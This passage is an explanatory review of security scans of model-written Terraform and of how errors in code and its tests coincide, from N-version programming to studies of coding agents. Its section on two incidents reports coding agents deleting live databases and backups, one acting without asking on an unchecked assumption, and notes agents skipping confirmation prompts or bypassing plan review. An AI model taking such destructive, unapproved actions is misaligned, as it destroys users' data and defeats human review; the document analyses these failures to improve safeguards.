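Two studies from August 2026 look at security more closely. In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026) had seven models write Terraform for 17 tasks involving storage, encryption keys and private networks. Each task had prompts with three levels of security detail, each with and without an example file. Five runs of each prompt produced 510 files per model. The researchers then ran two scanners, Checkov and Trivy, on the files that passed `terraform validate`. A file passed the Checkov scan if it broke none of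 Checkov's AWS rules, and the Trivy scan if it had no problems rated medium or worse.

When the prompt didn't mention security, the files almost never passed. Across all seven models, one file in the set used to compare the three levels passed Checkov and 11 passed Trivy. The table shows results for the most detailed prompt, except in the first column, which covers all prompts.

| Model | Valid files | Pass Checkov | Pass Trivy |
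|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 80.4% | 23.1% | 92.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.6% | 1.9% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 85.3% | 1.4% | 16.4% |
| WizardCoder 33B | 77.8% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 48.8% | 0.0% | 7.3% |

The other two models, CodeLlama 13B and Magicoder 7B, produced too few valid files for a useful comparison. WizardCoder wrote valid files about as often as Gemini, but almost none of its valid files passed a security scanner, so validity doesn't reliably show that a file is secure.

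The most detailed prompt listed the scanners' rules by number, with the settings each one requires. Claude's 92.5% therefore shows that it can follow a list of security rules, not that it would think of them itself. When the prompt didn't mention security, only four of Claude's files passed Trivy.

The Checkov failures are probably less serious than they look. The two most common were for buckets that didn't send event notifications (583 failures) and buckets that didn't keep a copy in another region (534). A small team may have good reasons to do without either. A private, encrypted bucket with no copy elsewhere would fail Checkov, even though nobody outside the team could read it. Trivy's results seem more useful for deciding whether a file is dangerous.

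### Whether models do worse than people

Vargas and colleagues didn't scan any files written by people, so their study can't show whether models do worse than the engineers they assist. Shaw (2026), in *Compared to What?*, ran 634 human-written files from three public repositories and 1,196 model-written files through three scanners: Checkov, Trivy and KICS. The nine models included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Shaw tested some of them in several reasoning modes, for 12 configurations in all.

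Shaw divided the number of findings in each file by the number of resources it declares, and compared files of similar size because smaller files have more findings per resource. Human-written files that declared one resource had 4.51 findings per resource, while those that declared twenty or more had 1.10.

| Resources in the file | Findings per resource, models relative to people |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 times |
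| 2 | 2.4 times |
| 3–5 | 2.3 times |
| 6–10 | 1.8 times |
| 11–20 | 2.3 times |
| 20 or more | 1.4 times, which could be chance |

Overall, the models' code had 3.5 times as many findings as code written by people, and all 12 configurations fell between 3.21 and 3.87. Asking a model to think step by step made no clear difference. Turning on Claude's built-in reasoning mode cut findings by about 13% on simple tasks, which leaves most of the gap.

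Some of the gap comes from the prompts. Of the 100 tasks, 52 asked for something insecure, such as a server with an open port for remote logins, so following the prompt would produce a finding. Shaw corrected the paper after an outside researcher, Lokesh Chauhan, noticed this in an earlier published version. Without those 52 tasks, every configuration still had at least 2.4 times as many findings as the human-written files. Only 15 tasks left security entirely to the model, too few to establish how models behave when the prompt doesn't mention it.

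The program Shaw used to count resources found an average of only 0.90 in the models' CloudFormation files and 1.15 in their files for Kubernetes, a system for running containers. Shaw acknowledges that these counts are too low, which makes the number of findings per resource too high. Files with uncounted resources also end up among the smallest files, where the gap is widest, so the undercount may have inflated both the 4.9 and the overall 3.5.

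Terraform files are a safer basis for comparison because the counting works best on them. The models' Terraform files averaged 4.60 findings per resource, about 1.7 times the 2.75 in files written by people. These averages aren't adjusted for file size. The models' files were much larger on average, which should have lowered their figure, so a proper adjustment would probably widen the gap.

The human-written files also weren't answers to the same tasks. Many were published examples, which their writers may have polished or deliberately kept minimal. The models' files probably produce more scanner findings than people's files, but how many more is uncertain. Researchers could measure the difference by giving engineers and models the same requests, with no mention of security, and scanning both sets of files.

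### When the agent also writes the tests or the policies

An agent that has declared the private bucket can also write a test for it. Terraform has its own test format, and the main part of such a test might look like this:

```
assert {
  condition     = aws_s3_bucket_public_access_block.exports.block_public_policy == true
  error_message = "The bucket must block public policies"
}
```

When this assertion runs against a plan, it compares the value in the file with a copy of that value, so it is bound to pass when first written. It will fail if somebody later changes `true` to `false`, which makes it a reasonable regression test. But it can't show that the agent misunderstood what "private" requires. If the agent had turned on only two of the four settings, it would probably have written assertions for only those two, and they would have passed.

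A scanner with a rule for each of the four settings would report the missing ones, because its rules don't depend on how the agent read the request. But the people who wrote those rules didn't know about the booking site, so they couldn't include one requiring exports to last a year. The tests in *SWE-InfraBench*, a benchmark for changes to existing infrastructure code, do cover what each task asked for. According to the paper (2026), they are fixed in advance, so the model being tested doesn't choose them.

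The agent can also write a more informative test. After a trial deployment, the test could try to download an export without logging in and expect a refusal. The response comes from AWS, so it could contradict the file, unlike a value copied from the file.

The same issue arises when agents write the policies. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) presents a system that turns sentences about who may do what into Rego rules. The system also generates one test request that the rule should allow and one that it should refuse. If the request that should be allowed lacks something the rule requires, the system reads the rule's conditions and adds the missing details to the test.

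Suppose the model turns the sentence "nurses may read the records of patients assigned to them" into an access rule, but adds a condition that the nurse must be on the day shift. The system gives the nurse in the test a day shift, so the test passes, although the rule would lock out every nurse at night. If the model instead omits the condition about assigned patients, the tests might check only that a nurse can read a record and a receptionist can't. Both tests would pass even though the rule lets every nurse read every record.

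The system produced a "fully correct" rule for 50.3% of 372 such sentences, compared with 15.3% for a single prompt to the same model. A rule counts as correct if it compiles, meets style requirements and passes its generated tests, which Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy acknowledge isn't the same as matching the original intent. Much of the gap between the system and the single prompt arose because the single prompt produced a rule for only 77 of the sentences. On those 77, the system scored 90.9% and the single prompt 74.0%.

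The system also checks the rule against the original sentence in two ways. If the sentence contains a phrase such as "their own records" or a word such as "pending", the rule must contain a matching condition. With the single prompt, the ownership condition was missing from 3 of 5 rules and the status condition from 4 of 9. The full system's rules had none missing, though the samples are tiny. These checks can catch a forgotten condition because they take their expected result from the sentence rather than the rule. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy plan to have a different model or a person produce the tests, so that the rule and its tests share fewer errors.

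*ARPaCCino* (2025) describes an agent that writes a Rego rule and then checks infrastructure against it. In one example, a user asks to allow only virtual machines with four cores. The agent's rule searches for machines with any other number and finds none, so the system confirms that the infrastructure complies. That verdict is right for the single machine in the example, but the rule searches only the main part of the Terraform plan. Larger projects often divide their files into modules, which the plan lists separately, so the rule would miss an eight-core machine inside one. To find that gap, somebody has to test the rule with a non-compliant machine in each place where a machine could be.

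### Why a trial deployment is limited evidence

Zhang and colleagues deployed each file in an account with no existing resources and deleted everything afterwards. This is a sound test of whether a file can create the resources it declares, but most changes to a running service start from existing infrastructure that holds data.

Suppose a scanner reports that the booking site's database isn't encrypted, so the agent adds `storage_encrypted = true` to the file. The new file is valid, deploys in an empty account and passes the scan. On the live site, however, AWS can't encrypt an existing database of this kind in place, so Terraform plans to delete the database and create another. Unless somebody has turned on deletion protection, applying the change could leave the site with an empty database.

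The replacement would appear in the plan for the live site, but not in a plan made in an empty account. An ordinary test can run again with fresh data after a failure, but if `terraform apply` deletes the only copy of the bookings, running it again won't bring them back. Trying the change on a copy of the live infrastructure with realistic data gives better evidence, though it costs more and the copy may still differ from the original.

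### Two agents that deleted live databases

In February 2026, Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code and Terraform to move a website to AWS when the agent wiped the live infrastructure of another of his projects, the course platform DataTalks.Club. This deleted a database with 2.5 years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, along with its automatic snapshots. AWS staff helped him restore the database, and the full recovery took about 24 hours. Grigorev describes the incident in alexeyondata's *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*.

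The agent had run `terraform destroy`, according to *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Rootly's interview with Grigorev. Fortune (2026) traces the loss to a setup mistake on a new laptop, which left the automation unable to tell the real system from the duplicates it was supposed to clean up. Terraform uses its state data to tell them apart. It plans to create everything again when that data is missing, and a command meant to remove duplicates removes the live system if Terraform is using the live system's state data. Tom's Hardware reports that Grigorev had also wanted the two sites to share their infrastructure, which Claude had advised against.

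No person checked whether the live site needed the objects that Terraform was about to delete. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) likewise points to a lack of manual review and of checks on the backups. Terraform prompts for confirmation before it destroys anything, but the prompt offers little protection if the agent can answer or skip it.

In April 2026, another agent, the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The agent was working in a *staging* environment, a copy of the service for trying out changes, when its login details didn't match. According to AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026), the agent tried to solve the problem without asking, by deleting a storage volume,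 which held the live data.

Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* quotes the company's founder, Jeremy Crane, as saying that a single request to the hosting company, Railway, deleted the database and all the backups kept with it. The outage lasted 30 hours. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the agent had assumed which environment the storage volume belonged to instead of checking, and that it had access to the live infrastructure. If its login details had worked only in staging, the same wrong assumption would have done little damage.

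Teams that use Terraform can save a plan, have a person or a program check it for deletions, and then apply exactly that plan. But an agent can bypass this check by sending requests directly to the hosting company, as happened at PocketOS. An agent's credentials should therefore not allow it to delete live data, and at least one backup should be kept where the agent can't reach it.

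## What independence between a test and the code means

Having a person check a Terraform plan before an agent applies it is useful only if that person would notice what the agent missed, and the same is true of tests. People who call such a check "independent" may mean that someone else did it, that the checker had not seen the author's work, or that the checker's mistakes are unrelated to the author's. A team can arrange the first two, and the test and the code can still contain the same mistake.

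### People, information and errors

Engineers who build critical systems usually take independence to mean *independence of people*. NASA uses independent verification and validation for its critical software, and names technical, managerial and financial independence as the key parameters. Roughly, the checkers form their own view of the problem, decide what to examine, and have a budget that the developers don't control. National Academies Press describes the aim as a team that can work without interference. Two standards, IEEE 1012 for verification and validation (IEEE, 2025) and DO-178C for aviation, also define independence mainly by who is responsible for the checking.

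Having testers report to a different manager from the one who promised the release date protects them from pressure to overlook faults. It does little about honest mistakes that the developer and the tester are both likely to make.

*Independence of information* concerns what each author had seen. A tester who has seen only the requirement has to work out the expected result from it, but one who reads the code first may adopt whatever result the code produces. An agent that writes tests in the same session as the code can see both the code and its own earlier reasoning about what the requirement meant.

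*Statistical independence* concerns the errors themselves. Let *C* be the event that the code is wrong on some input, and *T* the event that the check is wrong on that input. The errors are independent if

*P(C and T)* = *P(C)* × *P(T)*.

If a test and the code err independently, learning that the code is wrong on an input doesn't make it more likely that the test is wrong there too. If each is wrong on 1% of inputs, both are wrong on only 0.01%. A contract can require separate people to write the code and the test, and a harness can hide the code from the tester, but neither can guarantee that their errors are independent. Someone has to check this by counting how often each is wrong and how often both are wrong on the same input.

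Suppose the booking site compares times of day and ignores dates. A tester at another company, who has never seen the code, gets the requirement "refuse overlapping bookings of a room" and builds a spreadsheet to calculate the expected result of each test. The spreadsheet also ignores dates. In one test, a room is already booked from 23:00 to 01:00, and the test requests it from 23:30 to 00:30. Because 23:00 is a later time of day than 00:30, the code and the spreadsheet both treat the first booking as starting after the second one ends. The site accepts the request, which matches the spreadsheet's result, so the test passes. The tester and the developer worked for different companies and shared only the requirement, but they made the same mistake because bookings that run past midnight are easy to forget.

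The table shows how the people and the information can vary separately, and what can still make the errors coincide.

| Who writes the tests | Separate people? | Separate information? | What can still link the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent that wrote the code, in the same session | No | No | Anything it misread the first time |
| The same model in a new session, with only the requirement | No | Yes | Habits from its training |
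| A colleague who has read the code | Yes | No | The code suggests which result to expect |
| An outside tester with only the requirement | Yes | Yes | An unclear requirement, or a case that most people forget |

Errors in the code and the test can also be unrelated when the same author writes both. A programmer who types `i` for `j` in the code is probably not much more likely to make a matching mistake in the test. Separating the two tasks helps most with mistakes that come from a mistaken belief, such as a misunderstanding of what "overlapping" means, because an author who writes both files carries the same belief from one to the other.

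### Eckhardt and Lee's model

The theory of shared errors comes from *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program from one specification. The system runs every version on each input and uses the majority answer. Engineers had long used redundant hardware parts this way, assuming that the parts fail independently, and some hoped that separately written programs would too. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained why this is unlikely even if the teams never communicate.

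Let θ(*x*) be the share of all possible versions of the program, one from each programmer who might write it, that fail on input *x*. This is also the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on *x*. Some inputs are harder than others, so θ varies. Its average over the inputs that users send, E[θ], is the chance that a randomly chosen version fails on a random input from users.

Now choose two versions separately.

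1. On one particular input *x*, the first fails with probability θ(*x*) and so does the second. The choices were separate, so both fail with probability θ(*x*)².
2. Users send many different inputs. To find how often both versions fail in use, average over the inputs, which gives E[θ²].
3. The variance of θ, which measures how much the difficulty varies, is defined as Var(θ) = E[θ²] − (E[θ])². Rearranging gives

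E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

The term (E[θ])² is the probability that two versions would fail together if their failures were independent. A variance can't be negative, so on average two versions fail together at least that often. The two probabilities are equal only if every input is equally hard, apart from inputs that never occur.

Suppose half of all programmers get a certain tenth of the inputs wrong, and nobody gets any of the others wrong. Then θ is 0.5 on that tenth and 0 elsewhere.

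- A single version fails with probability 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05.
- Independence predicts that two versions both fail with probability 0.05² = 0.0025.
- They really both fail with probability 0.1 × 0.5² = 0.025, which is ten times as often.

The difference of 0.0225 is the variance of the failure probability across inputs. If the first version has failed, the input must be one of the hard ones, so the second version fails with probability 0.5 rather than 0.05. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, give the example of flight-control software, where landing in turbulent wind is harder than level flight in calm air. If one version fails and you know nothing else, the aircraft was probably in a difficult situation, so the other version is more likely to fail too.

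In this model, programmers don't copy each other, and their programs fail independently on any single input. Failures are dependent overall only because some inputs are harder than others. So good programs don't necessarily fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee constructed a hypothetical population in which a program fails on only about 2 inputs in 10,000, and no more than a tenth of programmers get any given input wrong. Getting the failure rate of a majority vote below one in a billion would take five programs if failures were independent, but takes seventeen in this model. On an input that 60% of programmers get wrong, adding programs makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

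The model describes an average over all the pairs of versions somebody might have picked, so two particular versions can still fail on entirely different inputs. Nobody can observe θ directly either, so the model is more useful for explaining why errors coincide than for predicting how often they will in a given project.

The result also assumes that both versions come from the same population. Popov and Littlewood (2004), in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, describe an extension by Littlewood and Miller in which the versions come from two different methods, *A* and *B*, each with its own difficulties. Both versions then fail with probability

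E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the two methods tend to fail on the same inputs, and negative if one tends to do well where the other does badly. If method *A* fails half the time on one tenth of inputs and never elsewhere, and method *B* does the same on a different tenth, they never fail together, although independence would predict a 0.0025 probability of both failing. A check that is strong where the author is weak therefore catches more of the author's mistakes than an independent check with the same overall reliability.

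Popov and Littlewood also show that if two separate teams debug their versions with the same test suite, the versions generally stop failing independently, even on a single input, because the suite leaves the same gaps in both. They show that a clarification of the requirement sent to every team can have a similar effect, and a wrong one puts the same mistake in every version. Sharing tests or clarifications can still be worthwhile, because the faults they remove may matter more than the diversity lost.

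### Knight and Leveson's 27 programmers

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported the best-known test of whether difficulty varies enough to matter in practice. Knight and Leveson gave the same specification to 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. It checked fifteen conditions, many geometric, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius.

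Knight and Leveson did not let the students discuss the project with each other. Each student received fifteen worked examples, and each finished program had to pass 200 random tests. The tests were different for each program, so that a shared set wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on the same million random inputs. A program failed on an input if any of its 241 outputs differed from those of a reference program, which had already been through several million tests.

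Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) gives 127 as the number expected if the programs failed independently. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, so chance can't explain it. Eight programs failed on each of two inputs.

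In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault appeared in programs from both universities. The program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with other programs. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar, which is what one would expect from Eckhardt and Lee's model.

The shared faults were mostly subtler than the individual ones. One student's individual fault, passing the wrong coordinate to a function, caused 1,297 failures. Four students shared the fault of comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are mathematically equivalent, but limited numerical precision made the answers differ in borderline cases. More than one student, when checking whether three points lie on a line, forgot one of the two ways this can happen. One of their programs failed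 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and tests may catch ordinary slips more easily, so a disproportionate share of the faults left in a finished program come from shared misconceptions. If so, the errors that remain after a team has removed the obvious bugs should be more alike.

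The specification was probably not the cause, because an earlier experiment had already exposed its ambiguities. But this experiment used only one problem, which students solved in programs of 327 to 1,004 lines, and Knight and Leveson say the result may not extend to other programs. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, they add that they had examined only one aspect of N-version programming, the statistical independence of failures. They didn't conclude that extra versions are useless.

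### The same problem, given to coding agents

In June 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with language models in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They gave the 1986 specification to 23 models running in five harnesses, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, and asked each model for the program in Pascal, Python and Rust, for a total of 69 programs. The agents got the same number of worked examples as the students and no hint about which algorithms to use.

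A program had to pass 200 random tests before the main trial, as in 1986. Of the 69 programs, 48 passed. Of the other 21, twelve never produced the required file, five crashed and four gave a wrong answer.

| | 1986, students | 2026, agents |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in the main trial | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Average failures per million inputs | 702 | 387 |
| Coincident failures expected under independence | 127 | 115 |
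| Coincident failures observed | 1,255 | 429 |

The agents' programs failed less often than the students', but this doesn't show that agents are more reliable than professional programmers. Shape of Code points out that later experiments with people also had much lower error rates than the 1986 experiment.

The agents' errors were not independent either, since they coincided nearly four times as often as would be expected if they were. The smaller ratio does not show that agents are more independent than students. In each experiment, one bad program caused more than half of all failures, which inflates the expected number of coincidences. Without the agents' worst program, which failed 10,469 times, the expected number would fall from 115 to about 31, while the observed number would barely change.

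#### Two kinds of circle

Nearly all the coincidences came from one mistake. Three of the fifteen conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. To decide this, a program must find the smallest circle that contains the points. For the two conditions that use points spaced apart in the data, many agents instead calculated the *circumcircle*, which passes through all three points.

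For some triangles the two circles are the same, but for a long, flat triangle they are very different. The points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) all fit inside a circle of radius 5 centred on (5, 0), but the circle that passes through all three has a radius of 13. If the condition is that the points fit inside a circle of radius 6, the correct result is true, but a program that uses the circumcircle returns false.

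The published figures imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs, and that 16 of those 18 failed on no others. Of these 16, eight were written in Rust, four in Python and four in Pascal. Using a different programming language, harness or model therefore did not guarantee a different error. Among pairs of failing programs from different harnesses, 87 of 158 failed on exactly the same inputs.

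Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That seems fair for a smaller problem with angles, where the specification didn't say which of two equivalent angles to compare, and rounding made the answers differ. But a question about whether points fit inside a circle isn't ambiguous. The agents had most likely learned a familiar formula that looks right. Giving the test writer and the code writer separate information doesn't help much with this kind of error, because both already know the formula.

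The repeat covers a single problem, with one program from each combination of harness, model and language. Another run would probably change the counts, but it is less likely to produce independent errors, because so many different models chose the same wrong circle.

### Twelve models on 224 problems

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues published a broader study in July 2026, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They had twelve models solve 224 programming contest problems in five languages, using three kinds of prompt: a plain request, a request to reason step by step, and a request for an unconventional solution. The models wrote five programs for each combination.

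The researchers discarded programs that failed any of three basic tests, much as an acceptance test would. They then ran the rest on about 30 tests per problem, roughly two thirds of them edge cases such as the largest allowed input. About 66% of program pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict on ordinary tests, and about 72% did on edge cases.

To measure this effect, the researchers simulated majority votes among three or five programs and compared the gain from voting with the gain expected if the programs failed independently. Suppose single programs solve 80% of problems, a majority vote solves 84%, and a vote among programs that failed independently would solve 90%. Voting then adds 4 percentage points instead of 10, or 0.4 of the gain expected with independent failures.

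| Programs in the vote | All combinations | All from one model | From at least two models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Five | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |

Voting therefore achieved less than half of the gain expected from independent programs, and about a quarter when a single model had written all the programs. Adding two more programs from the same model didn't raise that share. Changing only the programming language had a smaller effect, with a share of 0.37 for votes in one language and 0.44 for votes in mixed languages. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, even though one of the prompts asked for creative solutions.

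The choice of models mattered a lot. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the pair whose failures overlapped least, realised 0.59 of the gain with three programs and 0.69 with five. The most reliable pair was a different one, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, which reached a reliability of 0.97, but GPT-OSS alone reached 0.98. No mixture beat the best single model, so a team with a fixed budget might do better to pay for one stronger model than for several models.

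Two programs can disagree on many inputs, and so look more diverse than they are, even though they contain the same mistake. The researchers read about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, which asked whether values on a grid were connected, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns. Most of them failed because they relied on overall quantities, such as the size of the grid, and ignored how the values were arranged.

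Some of the measured correlation comes from the choice of baseline. Nogueira and colleagues calculate how often independent programs would fail together by assuming that all ordinary tests of a problem are equally hard, and likewise all edge cases. The variation in difficulty that Eckhardt and Lee describe would produce more shared failures than this baseline predicts, even if the models had nothing in common. This makes no difference to someone who relies on a vote, since the programs fail together either way, but the figures don't show how much of the overlap comes from hard problems and how much from similar models. The gap between 0.27 and 0.44 is better evidence that programs from one model share something extra.

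The study left out the largest frontier models, and many of the twelve models it included, such as GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, are now old. The stronger models in the study overlapped less with other models, but still overlapped heavily with themselves. Newer models will make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes may be just as alike. In the 2026 repeat of the missile problem, most programs were perfect, and most of the rest failed in the same place.

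### How much a correlated check still helps

A second program can still reveal errors even if it tends to fail on the same inputs as the first. In the example where half of all programmers get a tenth of the inputs wrong, a single program fails on 5% of inputs and two fail together on 2.5%. That is ten times the rate expected if they failed independently, but comparing the two programs would still expose half of each program's failures. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini review decades of work in *Modelling software design diversity* and find clear evidence that extra versions give some improvement, but no agreement on how much.

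Ron and colleagues argue in favor of agents. They combined their 48 programs into every possible three-program vote, 17,296 in all. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a vote. The worst vote failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. About 68% of the votes never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs.

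The average hides two very different effects, which the published figures allow one to separate.

| Average failures per million inputs | One program | Vote of three |
|---|---|---|
| On the 419 inputs that 18 programs got wrong | 157 | 131 |
| On all other inputs | 230 | under 1 |
| Total | 387 | 131 |

Voting removed practically all of the errors that programs made alone, most of which came from one very bad program. It removed only about a sixth of the errors from the shared mistake, because 18 of the 48 programs made that mistake and a random group of three often contains at least two of them. If the programs had failed independently, the average vote would have failed about 0.3 times per million inputs.

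A test works more like a comparison than a vote, because a single disagreement makes it fail. This makes it better at catching shared mistakes. If one of the 18 programs that get a circle wrong is compared with a program picked at random from the other 47, the second program is right 64% of the time (30 of 47), and the comparison reveals a difference for somebody to investigate. A check that finds about two thirds of the hardest errors is well worth running, but it doesn't justify multiplying two small failure rates together and concluding that both programs will hardly ever be wrong at once.

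### From two programs to a program and its test

These experiments compare programs with other programs. Knight and Leveson's students could write their own tests for debugging, but none of these studies examined whether an author's tests had the same faults as the author's code. The studies therefore don't establish how often a model's tests share the faults of its code. There are reasons to expect either more or less overlap than between two programs.

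A test can be easier to get right than the code it checks, because it needs the right answer for only one booking, while the code needs a rule that works for all of them. Many people who would forget about midnight when writing the rule would still see at once that a booking from 23:30 to 00:30 clashes with one from 23:00 to 01:00. Similarly, an agent that uses the wrong formula for a circle might still get the right answer for three points on a drawing.

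A false pass also requires the code and the test to have the same wrong answer. Knight and Leveson counted a coincident failure whenever two programs were both wrong, even if their outputs differed. If an order should cost 50, but the code calculates 47 and the test expects 45, the test fails and somebody looks into it. When the only possible answers are "accept" and "refuse", two wrong answers always match. So the risk of a false pass is probably greater when testing whether the site refuses a booking than when testing a complicated calculation.

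However, a test checks only the inputs its author thought of. Both experiments with the missile problem used a million random inputs, which included the flat triangles whether or not anyone had thought of them. The booking site's first test had the right expected result but never requested 10:30, so an experiment that compares only answers would have recorded no error in the test.

Self-written tests also usually lack the separation that these experiments enforced. The students weren't allowed to talk to each other, and every program came from a separate attempt at the specification. An agent that tests its own work has normally just written the code. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, two versions' errors on a single input are independent because the versions are chosen separately. If the test's author takes the expected result from the code, that assumption fails, and the test and the code can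 share more errors than the variance of θ would explain.

Popov and Littlewood's theory covers part of this situation. They consider testing two versions of a program by comparing their outputs, which needs no separate oracle. A difference shows that at least one version is wrong, but if both give the same wrong answer, the comparison finds nothing. In the most pessimistic case, whenever both versions fail on the same input, they give the same wrong answer. Testing then removes only the errors that one version makes alone, and the system that uses both versions gets no more reliable however long testing continues.

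Littlewood and colleagues apply the same mathematics to ways of finding faults in a single program. When some faults are harder for a method to find than others, running that method again finds fewer new faults than independence would predict, because the faults left over tend to be the ones it is bad at finding. A different method can find more new faults than independence would predict if it tends to miss different ones. By this reasoning, asking a model for twenty more tests of the same kind should help less than asking for a different kind of check. But the analysis takes the program as given and doesn't include the possibility that the program's author is also looking for the faults.

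One could combine these ideas. Let *c(x)* be the chance that the code is wrong on input *x*, and *m(x)* the chance that the tests miss this error, either because they try nothing like *x* or because they expect the same wrong result. If the two are independent on each single input, the chance that a user meets an error that the tests missed is

E[*c* × *m*] = E[*c*] × E[*m*] + Cov(*c*, *m*).

The covariance would be negative for a good tester, because *m* would be smallest on the inputs where programmers most often go wrong. If an agent overlooked midnight in both the code and the tests, the covariance would be positive. The studies of paired programs make a positive value plausible when one model writes both, and the twelve-model study suggests that using a second model would reduce it, but not to zero. Measuring the covariance requires experiments in which models write tests for code known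 to be wrong.

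## What happens when one model writes both the code and the tests

Several groups of researchers have had models write tests for code that they knew was wrong. Their results help to assess a common argument against relying on self-written tests:

1. Some faults in code come from misreading the requirement.
2. A model that has misread a requirement once tends to misread it the same way when it writes the tests, especially if it can see its own code.
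3. A test based on that misreading passes on the faulty code.
4. So a pass is weak evidence that the code has no such fault.

### Faults that don't come from a misreading

Tests that a model writes for its own code have a fair chance of exposing a slip, such as `<` typed for `<=`, because the model can still give the correct expected result. Crashes are even easier to catch, since most tests that run the crashing line will fail whatever the expected result is. The argument against relying on a model's tests of its own code therefore matters most for software whose faults come largely from misunderstandings.

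A model that treats the code as correct can miss even a crash. In the study by Charoosaei and colleagues, 37% to 57% of the tests that enforced a planted fault expected the code to raise an error, depending on the project.

Strong models may also misread clear requirements less often than the argument assumes. In *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small Python services, including one for booking rooms, each from a written specification with ten requirements. The model wrote the code and its own tests, and could revise both for up to five rounds. It built each service five times, and all 15 programs passed a hidden set of tests.

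Since the code was correct, the tests couldn't share a misreading with it, but they still had gaps. Sion and April ran them on 46 versions of the services, each with one planted fault, and the tests caught 85.1% of the faults on average. Tests that the same model wrote in a new session, partly before seeing the code, caught 95.4%.

One of the services took payments. If a dropped connection makes a customer's app send a payment twice, a key attached to the request lets the service detect the repeat and charge only once. The specification tied these keys to the user, not to the login session. Claude's code got this right every time, but its tests never checked it. If a later change tied the keys to the session, the tests would still pass, and a customer who logged in again before retrying could be charged twice.

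With a strong model and a precise specification, the main weakness may be cases the tests don't cover. But 15 programs for three small services are too few to show that misreadings are rare, and most requests to agents are much less precise than these specifications. The study also can't show whether Claude would repeat a misreading in its tests, because Claude never misread a requirement.

### Tests written before and after the code

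To study that, researchers need programs that a model got wrong. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026), a July study from the University of Luxembourg, collected them from three sets of Python tasks: HumanEval+, MBPP and BigCodeBench. The first two contain mostly short exercises, while BigCodeBench has harder tasks that use real software libraries. Each task comes with a description, a correct solution and a set of tests.

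Five models took part: GPT-5-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Llama 3.3 70B. The experiment had four stages:

1. Each model wrote ten programs for each task from the description.
2. The researchers kept only the programs that gave wrong answers. They discarded correct programs and programs that crashed.
3. They also discarded programs that failed more than half of the task's own tests. If several faulty programs remained for a task, they kept the one that failed the fewest.
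4. The model then wrote tests for the faulty program. If the tests didn't run, it could repair them, but it couldn't change an expected result just because a test had failed.

In one condition, the researchers imitated an ordinary session with a coding agent. The conversation contained the request and the faulty program, presented as the model's own reply, and the user then asked for tests. These tests caught about 14% of the faults. In another condition, the model started a new session and was given only the task description, and its tests caught about 25%. A fault counted as caught only if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on the correct one.

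The researchers also tried several other ways of showing the model its code. With every model, tests written from the description alone caught more faults than tests written in any of these ways.

| How the model wrote the tests | Percentage points below tests from the description alone, across the five models |
|---|---|
| In the same conversation as the code | 7.9–17.7 |
| In a new session, from the description and the code | 9.1–18.2 |
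| After summarising the code | 11.4–20.7 |
| After reasoning step by step | 9.5–25.8 |
| With a round of questions to check its own tests | 7.6–16.7 |

All these differences are statistically significant. The last three rows use techniques that often improve a model's answers, but none of them closed the gap. One plausible reason is that more thinking about a faulty program gives the model no new information about what the program was meant to do.

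Adding the description to the code hardly helped either. Detection rose by an average of 1.9 percentage points, which could be chance. The models seem to have relied mainly on the code even when the description was in the same prompt.

The description didn't have to be very good to be useful. For the MBPP tasks, the researchers weakened the descriptions in three ways, one of which was to make the wording vaguer. Tests written from the weakened descriptions alone still caught 10.6 to 14.0 percentage points more faults than tests written from both the original description and the code.

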